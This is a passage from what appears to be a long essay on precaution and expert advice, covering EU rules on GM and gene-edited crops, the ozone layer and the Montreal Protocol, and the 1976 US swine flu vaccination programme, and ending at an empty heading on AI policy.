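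Defenders can point out that these scientists raised the alarm themselves, against their short-term interests. The NIH also held an open meeting in February 1976 with advisers from law, ethics and consumer and environmental affairs, and later gave the public more seats on its advisory committee. Their best answer is probably the Cambridge review board, whose members had no careers in the field and still reached much the same conclusion. The board relied on experts for information, but it also heard from Wald's side.

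The choice of experts may have been a bigger problem than their self-interest. Molecular biologists knew how to splice genes, but few knew much about how bacteria cause disease or spread. Specialists in those questions were prominent only later, at Falmouth, and they were mostly reassuring about epidemics. If the organisers had put more of them in charge in 1975, the first rules might have been milder, or at least aimed more at hardy bacteria and less at K-12.

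The other main criticism is that the agenda was too narrow. David Baltimore opened the Asilomar conference by setting aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. The organisers knew about the wider questions, as Berg had discussed the new biology with the ethicist Leon Kass at a dinner in 1970 and in letters afterwards. The argument for leaving these questions out is that 150 people could agree on laboratory safety in four days but could not have agreed on much else. A treaty banning biological weapons was also due to come into force a month later.

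The Soviet Union, which had joined the treaty, secretly ran a large weapons programme and used genetic engineering to make disease-causing bacteria resistant to antibiotics. One of the fears of 1974 had come true, but the work was deliberate, and better safety cabinets could not have prevented it. The best-known discussion of the technology's dangers had dealt almost entirely with accidents. Its neglect of weapons may not have changed what happened, since American guidelines did not reach Soviet laboratories.

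### The same technology on European farms

By the mid-1990s companies were selling crops with genes from other species, mostly to help the plants survive weedkiller or kill insects. Genetically modified (GM) soya first reached Europe in 1996, a few months after the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. Many Europeans were unwilling to believe official assurances about food.

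European law already required approval for each GM crop. The European Union stopped approving new ones after October 1998, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing. Greece helped lead this unofficial moratorium, according to Dnews' *Η Σλοβακία δείχνει τον δρόμο για τα μεταλλαγμένα*. Approvals resumed in May 2004, once the new rules were in place.

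The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" in handling applications, and that bans in six member states were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU was entitled to require approval before sale.

In 2015 the EU allowed member states to ban the growing of approved GM crops for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy, land use or economic effects. Seventeen countries and four regions opted out. Europe's farmers have grown hardly any GM crops except one insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain, although Europe imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed.

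Gene editing then made the old law harder to apply, because it can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot without adding anything from another species. European law exempted plants made by older methods from GM regulation. In one of these methods, breeders exposed seeds to radiation, which changes DNA at random, and kept the useful mutants. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover the newer techniques, so plants with small, deliberate changes faced full GM regulation even though plants with many random changes were exempt.

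### The law of 2026

The EU took eight years to change this. The *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) cites a 2021 study by the European Commission, the EU's executive, which concluded that the existing law was no longer fit for such plants. The Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and the European Parliament approved them on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update*. Most Greek members from the governing side appear to have backed a change their country would once have opposed.

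The regulation divides the plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, within limits on the size and number of changes. Most GM law will no longer apply to them. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes, as well as those that tolerate weedkiller or make a known insecticide, however small the change. These plants still need a risk assessment and approval. England has had similar rules for category 1-type plants since 2025, as Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) notes.

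Seed from category 1 plants must carry a label, but food from them need not. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) says that organic farmers may not use either category and that member states may still ban the growing of category 2 plants. The European Commission explains that the law came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, and that these plants remain under the old rules until then.

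The law may also not survive in its present form. Slovakia has sued the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, at the Court of Justice, as GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports. Eight companies and four farm associations have asked the lower General Court to annul the law. Their lawyer, Gerd Winter, told taz in *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* that counting changes to the DNA is misleading, since a small change can have a large effect on the plant. He is right about small changes, but the same is true of the chance mutations that conventional breeders use without special assessment.

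Testbiotech (2026), a group that scrutinises genetic engineering, accuses the EU's food safety authority of ignoring studies of possible harm to pollinators and soil life. The authority still finds no new kinds of risk. Its position looks stronger for the smallest edits, because the same changes also occur in ordinary breeding.

### Too much caution, or a choice about more than safety?

The argument that Europe overreacted starts with the EU's own research. By 2010 it had funded more than 130 projects on the safety of GM organisms over some 25 years, and the Commission concluded that these organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. If safety was the reason for the strict rules, they should have started to loosen then. But the 2001 law had no trigger, a condition fixed in advance that would loosen the rules, so only a new law could change them. Even the 2026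 reform keeps the old rules for crops with genes from other species, the subject of the original dispute. The strict rules hurt plant breeders, farmers who might have used less insecticide and, as with the drug lag, everyone who would have benefited from crops that nobody developed.

The opposing view is that Europeans were deciding what kind of farming they wanted. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), which represents Austria's organic farmers, says the new law restricts freedom of choice because shoppers won't be able to tell which food comes from edited plants. Other organic groups worry that patents will give a few companies control over seed. Feeding trials can't settle who should own seeds, and elected governments may reasonably act on that question. The American guidelines were an easier case in this respect because they covered work in sealed laboratories, not food.

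One reply is that labels would let people avoid these foods without stopping anyone else from growing or buying them. Labels work fairly well for shoppers but less well for farmers, because pollen spreads between fields. Winter's clients fear that an organic farmer could lose her certificate because of what her neighbour has planted. The new law partly deals with this by not treating unavoidable traces of category 1 plants as a breach of the organic rules.

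The critics have a better case on labels than on safety. According to the regulation, laboratories cannot distinguish some edited plants from conventional ones, so inspectors could not always check a label by testing the food. But organic labels also depend largely on records and inspections, and seed will carry a label anyway.

Many opponents make both arguments. BIO AUSTRIA also says that the law violates the precautionary principle, and the Slovak government cites public protest and effects that it considers too little known. Better safety data could answer the precautionary argument but would not resolve the objections to patents or the demand for labelling. Rules that rest on both arguments are therefore hard to loosen, even after the safety evidence is in.

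## The ozone layer from 1974: a real risk that took an unforecast form

The European Union could loosen its rules on GM crops only by passing a new law. By contrast, the governments that signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, promised to review their controls every few years and gave themselves a quicker way to tighten them. They soon needed it because, although scientists had identified the chemicals responsible in 1974, nobody had predicted where the worst damage would appear or how quickly.

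### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage crops and cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Thomas Midgley, who had worked on the lead additive for petrol, led the team that developed them as refrigerants around 1930. They were not flammable or toxic, unlike the ammonia and sulphur dioxide in earlier refrigerators, and companies later used them in spray cans, foams and air conditioners. The British scientist James Lovelock built an instrument sensitive enough to detect them in the atmosphere. He assumed that they were inert and harmless, as Haas (1992) notes in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*.

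In June 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a paper in Nature on what eventually happens to CFCs. They described a sequence of four steps:

1. Hardly anything in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, and rain doesn't wash them out. They last for decades and slowly mix upwards into the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there knocks a chlorine atom (Cl) off the molecule.
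3. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom is unchanged after the last step, so it can react with another ozone molecule. One atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. It does so intermittently, because chlorine spends much of its time bound in compounds that don't destroy ozone, which chemists call reservoirs. The two reservoirs are hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate.

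CFCs already in the air would keep releasing chlorine for decades after production stopped. A government that waited to act until it could measure the loss of ozone would therefore make a larger loss unavoidable.

### Ten years of changing forecasts

The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, published four estimates of how much ozone would eventually be lost worldwide if CFC emissions continued at roughly the same rate.

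| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

Estimates of ozone loss changed because laboratories kept remeasuring the reactions. In 1976 chemists realised that chlorine nitrate tied up more chlorine than they had allowed for, which lowered the estimate. The next year they found that a reaction between hydrogen and nitrogen compounds was much faster than they had thought, which raised the estimate again. Further measurements lowered it in the early 1980s.

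The models were also incomplete. Haas counts at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes in the stratosphere, but most models included about 150 of these or fewer. Modellers then had to project the results over a century, so a small change in their guesses about sales made a large difference. The predicted damage to health was 90% greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5% a year than if they grew by 1.2%.

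### The aerosol ban of 1978

American officials acted while estimates of ozone loss were still changing. Congress held its first hearing in December 1974, six months after the paper. In the summer of 1975, a White House task force called CFC emissions "a legitimate cause for concern" and recommended restrictions if the Academy confirmed its view.

But nobody was sure who could restrict CFC sprays. *Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997) describes how the Justice Department reviewed existing laws and found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate pesticide sprays, the Food and Drug Administration could regulate sprays for food, drugs and cosmetics, and a third agency could regulate most other consumer products. No agency had authority over industrial or car industry sprays. Congress filled part of the gap with a law on toxic substances in October 1976,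 and in December 1978 the government banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential aerosols.

"Nonessential" meant that a substitute was readily available. A deodorant maker could use a pump or another propellant, usually a hydrocarbon, which was cheaper than a CFC but flammable. Officials postponed action on refrigerators and air conditioners, which were harder to change. Aerosols accounted for roughly half of American CFC use, so the ban achieved a lot at little cost. It would have been a sensible precaution under almost any of the Academy's estimates.

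In 1977, Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to require the head of the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere in a way that endangered public health or welfare. The amendment did not require proof of harm, but it left the decision to the administrator's judgement.

In October 1980 the EPA called for an immediate freeze on CFC production. Ronald Reagan won the presidential election a month later, and Anne Gorsuch, his choice to run the agency, had little interest in further controls. Representative Thomas Luken and Senator Lloyd Bentsen tried to remove the EPA's duty to regulate and limit it to research. The Academy's lower 1982 estimate helped their case, but Senator Robert Stafford led a successful effort to keep the duty in the law.

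Luken and Bentsen reasonably argued that if a response should grow with the evidence, it should also shrink when the evidence weakens. The American rules on recombinant DNA had loosened in this way, but they did so after biologists had run fairly direct tests of the feared accident. The ozone forecasts, by contrast, had fallen because modellers put new reaction rates into models that still left out part of the chemistry.

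### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had been falling, and by October 1984 were about a third below their 1960s level. The models had predicted a loss of a few per cent, spread across the world and over many decades. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors.

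Scientists argued for two years over the cause. Some blamed chlorine, while others thought changing winds were bringing in air with less ozone, or that a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroyed the ozone.

The models had not predicted the hole because they included only reactions between gases. Every winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, cuts off the air over Antarctica from the rest of the stratosphere. The trapped air becomes so cold that thin clouds form. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react with each other on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into single atoms, which within weeks destroy most of the ozone in a layer several kilometres deep. The particles also retain nitrogen that would otherwise bind the chlorine again. Later in the spring the vortex breaks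 up, air from further north flows in, and the hole closes until the following year.

The modellers had therefore been wrong to treat chlorine held in the two reservoirs as harmless to ozone. Adding one of these reservoirs, chlorine nitrate, to their models had lowered their forecasts of ozone loss in 1976.

The gradual loss in the forecasts was also happening. In March 1988 an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone over the northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and Americans live, had fallen by about 2 to 3% since 1969. Molina and Rowland were right about the cause, and the first forecasts were right that losses would occur worldwide. But the forecasts missed the largest loss, which came decades earlier than anyone expected and over Antarctica, where hardly anyone lived. The error mattered less than it might have, because cutting CFC production reduces the damage wherever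 it occurs. If governments had instead prepared for a slow global loss by advising people to use more sunscreen, they would have done nothing about the Antarctic hole.

### A treaty before the proof

Governments had signed a first agreement, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, two months before the British paper. The convention committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. They adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

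Research aircraft were still flying into the hole from southern Chile at the time. Their instruments showed that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose, and the scientists announced their first results on 30 September, two weeks after the treaty. In October the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told Congress that there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial chlorine was largely responsible. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later titled an article about the treaty "Acting Before the Disaster".

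The title gives the delegates slightly too much credit. They lacked proof of the cause, but they had known about the hole for two years, and many scientists already suspected CFCs. On 6 September, ten days before the signing, the British newspaper The Observer ran the headline "Cancer-Causing Hole in the Sky Is Man-Made". But the models that the negotiators used to compare possible cuts still left out the hole. The hole probably made the talks more urgent but had little effect on the size of the cuts.

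### A partial cut that governments could tighten

The 1987 treaty required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of the five main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. They also had to freeze their consumption of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and members had to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined.

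Even if every country had complied, this would not have been enough to stop chlorine in the stratosphere from rising. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, call the strategy "start and strengthen". Several contributors to the special issue helped run the treaty and praise it warmly, but later events support them on this point.

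The review clause required governments to assess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They set up three panels to do this, covering the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of alternatives. The third panel included engineers from the industries that used the chemicals, who could tell governments which uses had a workable substitute.

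The treaty also made it easier to speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list than to add a new one. If enough members voted for a faster schedule, it bound all of them, and their parliaments did not have to ratify it. To add a chemical, governments had to negotiate an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

The head of the EPA called for a total ban in September 1988, before the treaty came into force on 1 January 1989. The European Community's members backed one the following March. At the first scheduled review, in London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and two years later they moved the date to 1996.

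Unlike the experts who cleared leaded petrol in 1926, the Montreal negotiators set dates for reviewing the evidence again, but they did not specify how governments had to respond to the findings.

The reviews also helped with a problem the treaty had made worse. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and barely affect ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. This is another of the substitute risks Sunstein describes. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the treaty to include HFCs.

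### Expert network or cheap substitutes?

Haas attributes the ban to an epistemic community, a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who shared their concern. He drew on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where the UN Environment Programme has its headquarters. He argues that the network's members collected the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and in some cases took control of the channels through which governments made decisions. Their greatest success was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, because other governments and companies then had to adapt.

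Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* gives more credit to substitutes. DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement for its CFCs in 1976 and in 1980 patented a way to make it. Around the time of the Montreal Protocol, it applied for more than 20 further patents on alternatives. A company that expects to sell the replacement has much less reason to fear a ban. The small number of producers also helped. Pieter Winsemius, a former Dutch environment minister, said at the time that only 38 companies in the world made CFCs and that they would all fit in one room.

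Public pressure has little role in either account. In an American poll taken a few months after the signing, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern.

The timing fits Haas better. DuPont had a promising substitute by 1980 but opposed regulation, and it largely shelved its research on alternatives soon afterwards, when new rules seemed unlikely. In early March 1988 its chairman told senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. The NASA panel reported the northern ozone losses on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. If profit from substitutes had been enough to win its support for a ban, the company could have asked for one years earlier. Probably only the treaty guaranteed a market for substitutes, but that means regulation had to come first, and something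 other than substitutes has to explain the regulation.

The order in which governments acted fits Pielke's account better. They banned CFCs in spray cans nine years before they agreed on cuts for refrigerators. Later they had much more trouble with methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone. According to Canan and colleagues, farming interests backed by Australia, Canada and the United States delayed its phase-out. The treaty and its expert panels were the same, so expert advice evidently achieved less when a well-organised industry wanted to keep using a product.

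Pielke himself quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who compares regulation and substitutes to the chicken and the egg. Companies would not develop substitutes without the prospect of regulation, and many officials would not regulate without the prospect of substitutes.

A third explanation is the law. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for failing to act under the 1977 clause. Pielke and Betsill argue that the settlement brought the agency back into the issue and the United States into serious negotiations. Scientists had advised Washington throughout the early 1980s without achieving either result. Luck also helped. A small committee of past, present and future chairs prepared the European Community's position, and Britain, which was reluctant to act, had no seat on it for part of the talks.

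The comparison with leaded petrol suggests why substitutes alone are not enough. Alcohol could have replaced lead in the 1920s, but the companies that sold the lead had little to gain from alcohol, whereas DuPont could expect to make money from HFCs. The two cases also differed in who did the research. In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making any CFCs that reputable evidence showed to be a health hazard, much as Robert Kehoe had promised about lead fifty years earlier, and CFC makers paid for research through their trade association. But that year Congress also told NASA to study the upper atmosphere, so the companies did not employ most of the people who could prove them wrong.

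### The recovery so far

The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that supports the treaty, says governments have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The chemicals already in the atmosphere are disappearing slowly. According to the World Meteorological Organization's press release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, their concentration in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared.

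In the 2022 UN assessment, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if governments kept their policies. American researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, lists the next full assessment for release at the end of 2026 on its web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

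A single year shows little about this trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in decades. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). But the 2026 hole, which covered 10.5 million square miles at its peak, was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size to an unusually strong and persistent polar vortex. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

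His estimate depends on a model, as does any figure for the harm the treaty has prevented. Canan and colleagues cite a UN assessment that the treaty would prevent 2 million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030. Nobody can observe the world without the treaty, but scientists can measure chlorine and ozone and know how chlorine destroys ozone, so the evidence that the controls worked is much stronger than it is for the year-2000 repairs.

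The treaty still exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because the negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Together with debris from spacecraft, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Governments could close this gap with the same procedures they used to tighten the CFC cuts. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they asked the science panel for more work on a separate issue, the discrepancy between reported and measured emissions of one HFC, but they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

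## Swine flu in 1976: mass vaccination against an epidemic that did not come

The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol began with a partial cut and gave themselves a way to tighten it. In March 1976, by contrast, the American government responded to a small outbreak in one army camp by committing itself to vaccinating the whole country against an influenza virus that then disappeared.

The 1976 swine flu case involved a virus rather than a technology, but experts were again warning officials about a disaster that had not started. The case is also the best-documented false alarm to come out of expert advice. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, accepted as real only four of the 88 alleged false alarms in the European Environment Agency's second volume: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary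 in 1977, asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to find out what had happened. For *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they used official files and interviews, and tried to get at least three people's accounts of every meeting.

### Fort Dix and the memory of 1918

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, a training camp in New Jersey, began reporting coughs and fevers. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Martin Goldfield, the state's chief epidemiologist, bet the senior army doctor that the camp had an influenza epidemic, and won. Several samples contained the Victoria strain, then the usual flu, but his laboratory could not identify the virus in some others. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta reported that four men, including the one who died, had had swine flu.

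Doctors eventually confirmed 13 cases, and blood samples suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, the director of the national infectious-disease institute at the time later put the number at about 200 and recalled that the illness was mostly mild. By March nobody had found the virus spreading between people outside the camp, whether in nearby towns, at other army bases or abroad.

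CDC was worried because the virus had clearly passed from person to person, which nobody had seen swine flu do on this scale since the 1920s. Its surface proteins differed from those of the Victoria strain, so recent bouts of flu gave no protection, and people under 50 had probably never been exposed to a similar virus. Scientists also believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people worldwide, many of them healthy young adults. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* estimates that 546,000 of the dead were Americans. CDC had no evidence that the Fort Dix virus was as deadly, but no laboratory test could rule it out.

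Many specialists thought a pandemic was due anyway. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the most respected of them, wrote in the New York Times that week that pandemics came every 11 years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) quotes his headline, which began "Flu to the Starboard! Man the Harpoons!" Three dates are weak evidence of a cycle, and a historical study of 250 years that Neustadt and Fineberg cite found gaps of 10 to 49 years between definite pandemics.

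### The memo of March 1976

CDC's committee of outside vaccine experts met on 10 March. Companies grow flu vaccine in hens' eggs, and they had just used up their eggs on Victoria vaccine for the following winter. To make a swine flu vaccine as well, they had to order more eggs almost at once.

Everyone on the committee agreed that a pandemic was possible. Kilbourne thought it very likely. Most of the others later told interviewers that they had privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but nobody mentioned a number at the meeting. The committee agreed that companies should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it to people.

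Russell Alexander, a public health professor from Seattle, asked how far the preparations and the disease would have to go before officials chose to store the vaccine instead of using it. A New York Times reporter who was in the room recalled that nobody answered him.

David Sencer, CDC's director, then wrote a nine-page memo for the health secretary, David Mathews, and through him for the White House. Sencer saw a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the next winter. He gave no probability and did not forecast how severe the disease would be, but he cited the 1918 death toll near the top of the memo. He offered four options. The first was to do nothing. The second was to have enough vaccine made for everyone and leave people to get it from their usual doctors, and the third was a programme run entirely by government. He recommended the fourth, in which public clinics and private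 doctors would together vaccinate 213 million people in three months, at a cost of $134 million.

Sencer called the situation "go or no go" and gave the government about two weeks to decide. The government did have to decide that quickly whether to secure eggs for producing the vaccine. The decision to give injections could have waited, since they could not start until the summer, but Sencer had combined the two decisions.

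Because the memo contained no probability, its readers supplied their own. On 15 March, after meeting Sencer, Mathews wrote to the budget director that projections showed the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He had taken the 1918 death toll, doubled it for the larger population and treated a possible epidemic as certain. Mathews later explained that an "unknown" probability had to be more than zero, and that this was enough to justify acting, because no politician could tell voters after an epidemic that he had thought a risk of 2% or 5% too low to spend money on.

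Budget officials suspected that the CDC was exaggerating, but they had time to do little except question the cost. One participant called the memo "a gun to our head", because somebody would leak it if Ford turned it down.

### Ford and the scientists

President Ford tried to check the advice. On 22 March he told his staff that he wanted to hear from the best scientists himself, and two days later a group of them came to the White House. It included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed competing polio vaccines and disliked each other. Ford's aide James Cavanaugh thought Salk would find any weakness in the plan. Alexander was not there because Cavanaugh had never heard of him and nobody else suggested him.

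Salk and Sabin both backed the plan. Ford asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and got a long silence. He then offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who preferred to speak to him alone, and apparently nobody came.

Ford took this as unanimous support, but many of his guests thought he had already decided and had invited them for appearances. One later regretted not telling him to hold off on vaccination until the threat was real.

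That afternoon, with Salk and Sabin beside him, Ford asked Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States". Congress agreed, and he signed the appropriation on 15 April. He was running against Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, and some CBS reporters suspected an election stunt. Neustadt and Fineberg found no sign of one. Ford's advisers had warned him that he could only lose politically, because people would remember their sore arms if no epidemic came and would say he should have done more if one did.

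### The insurers' refusal

The plan assumed that one dose would protect anyone, but in the spring trials one type of vaccine gave many children sore arms or fevers and the other failed to protect them. Officials therefore postponed vaccinating children, who had been the main spreaders of flu in earlier pandemics. When they settled on two doses in November, they had enough of the right vaccine for only one child in twelve.

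In June the insurance industry announced that it would not cover the manufacturers. Two years earlier an appeal court had upheld an award of $200,000 to a baby who caught polio after receiving Sabin's vaccine. But insurers feared legal bills more than large awards. If 200 million people were vaccinated, many would later fall ill for unrelated reasons, and insurers would have to defend the companies against every baseless claim. Without insurance the companies refused to bottle the vaccine, and by late July about 100 million doses were in bulk storage.

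On 19 July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability unknown. There had been no outbreak anywhere since Fort Dix, and most specialists felt the odds were falling every week. But as Neustadt and Fineberg point out, officials could not lower a probability they had only called unknown. If Cooper had said 10% in March and 2% in July, Ford would have had a reason to reconsider.

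Congress was reluctant to help insurers and drug companies until the start of August, when people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia began dying of a mysterious lung disease. Swine flu was a suspected cause for four days, until CDC ruled it out on 5 August. By then Congress had made good progress on a bill, which Ford signed a week later. The new law required anyone with a claim over the vaccine to bring it against the federal government.

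### Forty million injections

Vaccination began on 1 October, about three months late. On 11 October three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died shortly after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic. Nine states suspended their programmes. CDC then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die each day, so a few were bound to die soon after a vaccination. The explanation was sound, but officials had expected such coincidences and could have warned the states and the press about them.

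By 16 December more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous flu season. Some small states had vaccinated 80% of their adults, while others had vaccinated 10% or fewer. By then doctors had found only one new case of swine flu that they couldn't trace directly to pigs, in Missouri.

In late November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis that spreads up the body. Within about a week CDC had heard of several more cases in three states. It surveyed neurologists in 11 states, and the early results suggested that vaccinated people were at greater risk. Officials could not ask people to consent to a risk that nobody had measured, so on 16 December they suspended the programme, which never resumed on a large scale.

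By January, CDC's data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome 11 times as likely. Even so, only about one vaccinated person in 105,000 would develop it, and about one in 2 million would die. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would have caused roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. Another drawback, according to Hansen and Tickner, was that the programme took resources away from other health risks.

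Few people would have worried about those odds during a serious epidemic. In February 1977, after Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home, Califano released the combined vaccine against swine and Victoria flu for use in elderly and chronically ill people. The side effect was as likely as it had been in December, but the vaccine could now protect them from a flu that was spreading.

### Making the vaccine and waiting

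In April Alexander wrote to Sencer that the government should make the vaccine and prepare to use it, but vaccinate people only if there was another outbreak. Goldfield said much the same in public, and colleagues never forgave him. By June Sabin had changed his mind and agreed. He wanted to train volunteers in every neighbourhood to vaccinate the area within a day or two if the virus returned.

CDC argued that relying on a stockpile would be too slow. Air travel could spread a new strain across the country in less than two months, while a vaccination campaign would take two or three months, and each person would need another two weeks to become immune. Officials also dreaded explaining, after people had died, that the vaccine had been in the refrigerator. The objection was serious, since stockpiled vaccine would probably have come too late for some victims of a first wave.

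The risk of stockpiling the vaccine depended on how fast the country could vaccinate people once an outbreak began, and CDC hadn't examined this closely. Its brief staff study assumed that emergency clinics would close on Sundays and that many of their workers would start untrained. One state commissioner later claimed that he could have covered his whole state in six weeks, but this was never tested. The official plan was not much safer in practice. The vaccine was still in vats in August 1976, the same month in which the deadly phase of the 1918 pandemic had begun. The country had an accidental stockpile all summer, but not the volunteers to use it quickly.

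Other governments were more restrained. Britain planned to vaccinate high-risk groups and keep a small stockpile, while Canada's health authorities aimed to cover about half the population. But most countries couldn't have afforded the American plan, so their caution doesn't prove they judged the risk better.

Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that the government should have separated the decision to buy the vaccine from the decision to use it. It could have ordered the vaccine in March, when the eggs needed to produce it were urgent, and begun vaccination only after a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. They also wanted officials to publish their assumptions at the start and say what evidence would change their plans. Congress's auditors had recommended fixed dates for reviewing such programmes, but a review achieves little if nobody has written down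 what it should check. Neustadt and Fineberg admit that waiting would mean some people somewhere had to die before anyone knew how deadly a new flu was, since no test could predict it.

### Bad luck and bad judgement

Ford's decision to order the vaccine was defensible even though the virus disappeared. The flu of 1957 killed more than 60,000 Americans. Even a 2% chance of a repeat amounts to an expected 1,200 deaths, and a 20% chance to 12,000. A vaccine would have prevented only some of them, but $135 million was a reasonable price for insurance against that risk. If a pandemic like that of 1918 had arrived and the government had made no vaccine, the public would have judged the government far more harshly than it judged Ford.

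Giving the vaccine to healthy people when no second outbreak had occurred is harder to defend than having it ready. Reuel Stallones, a member of the CDC's committee, reasoned that avoidable harm would occur only if there were an epidemic and no vaccination programme, but this ignored any harm from the vaccine itself. Most of the protection came from having the vaccine ready. Each month without a case reduced the benefit of injecting it, while the risk of side effects stayed the same.

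Nobody could have known in March that the virus would vanish or how often the vaccine would cause paralysis, but somebody had noticed nearly every other problem in time. CDC staff had proposed a fix for the manufacturers' liability in January, before they had heard of Fort Dix, and in April an insurer warned the drug company Merck that it might not cover the vaccine. The day after Ford's announcement, outside scientists asked for a trial of two doses. Michael Hattwick, who ran CDC's monitoring of side effects, expected some neurological complications and thought Guillain-Barré syndrome was a likely one, but nobody worked out in advance what to do if he found it.

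Neustadt and Fineberg blame this partly on experts who were too sure of theories built on "meagre evidence", and partly on health officials who saw a chance to promote preventive medicine. They concede that they were judging with hindsight, but they hardly needed it for their main point, because Alexander had asked the right question three days before Sencer finished his memo.

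## AI from 2023 to early 2025: expert statements and the first government measures

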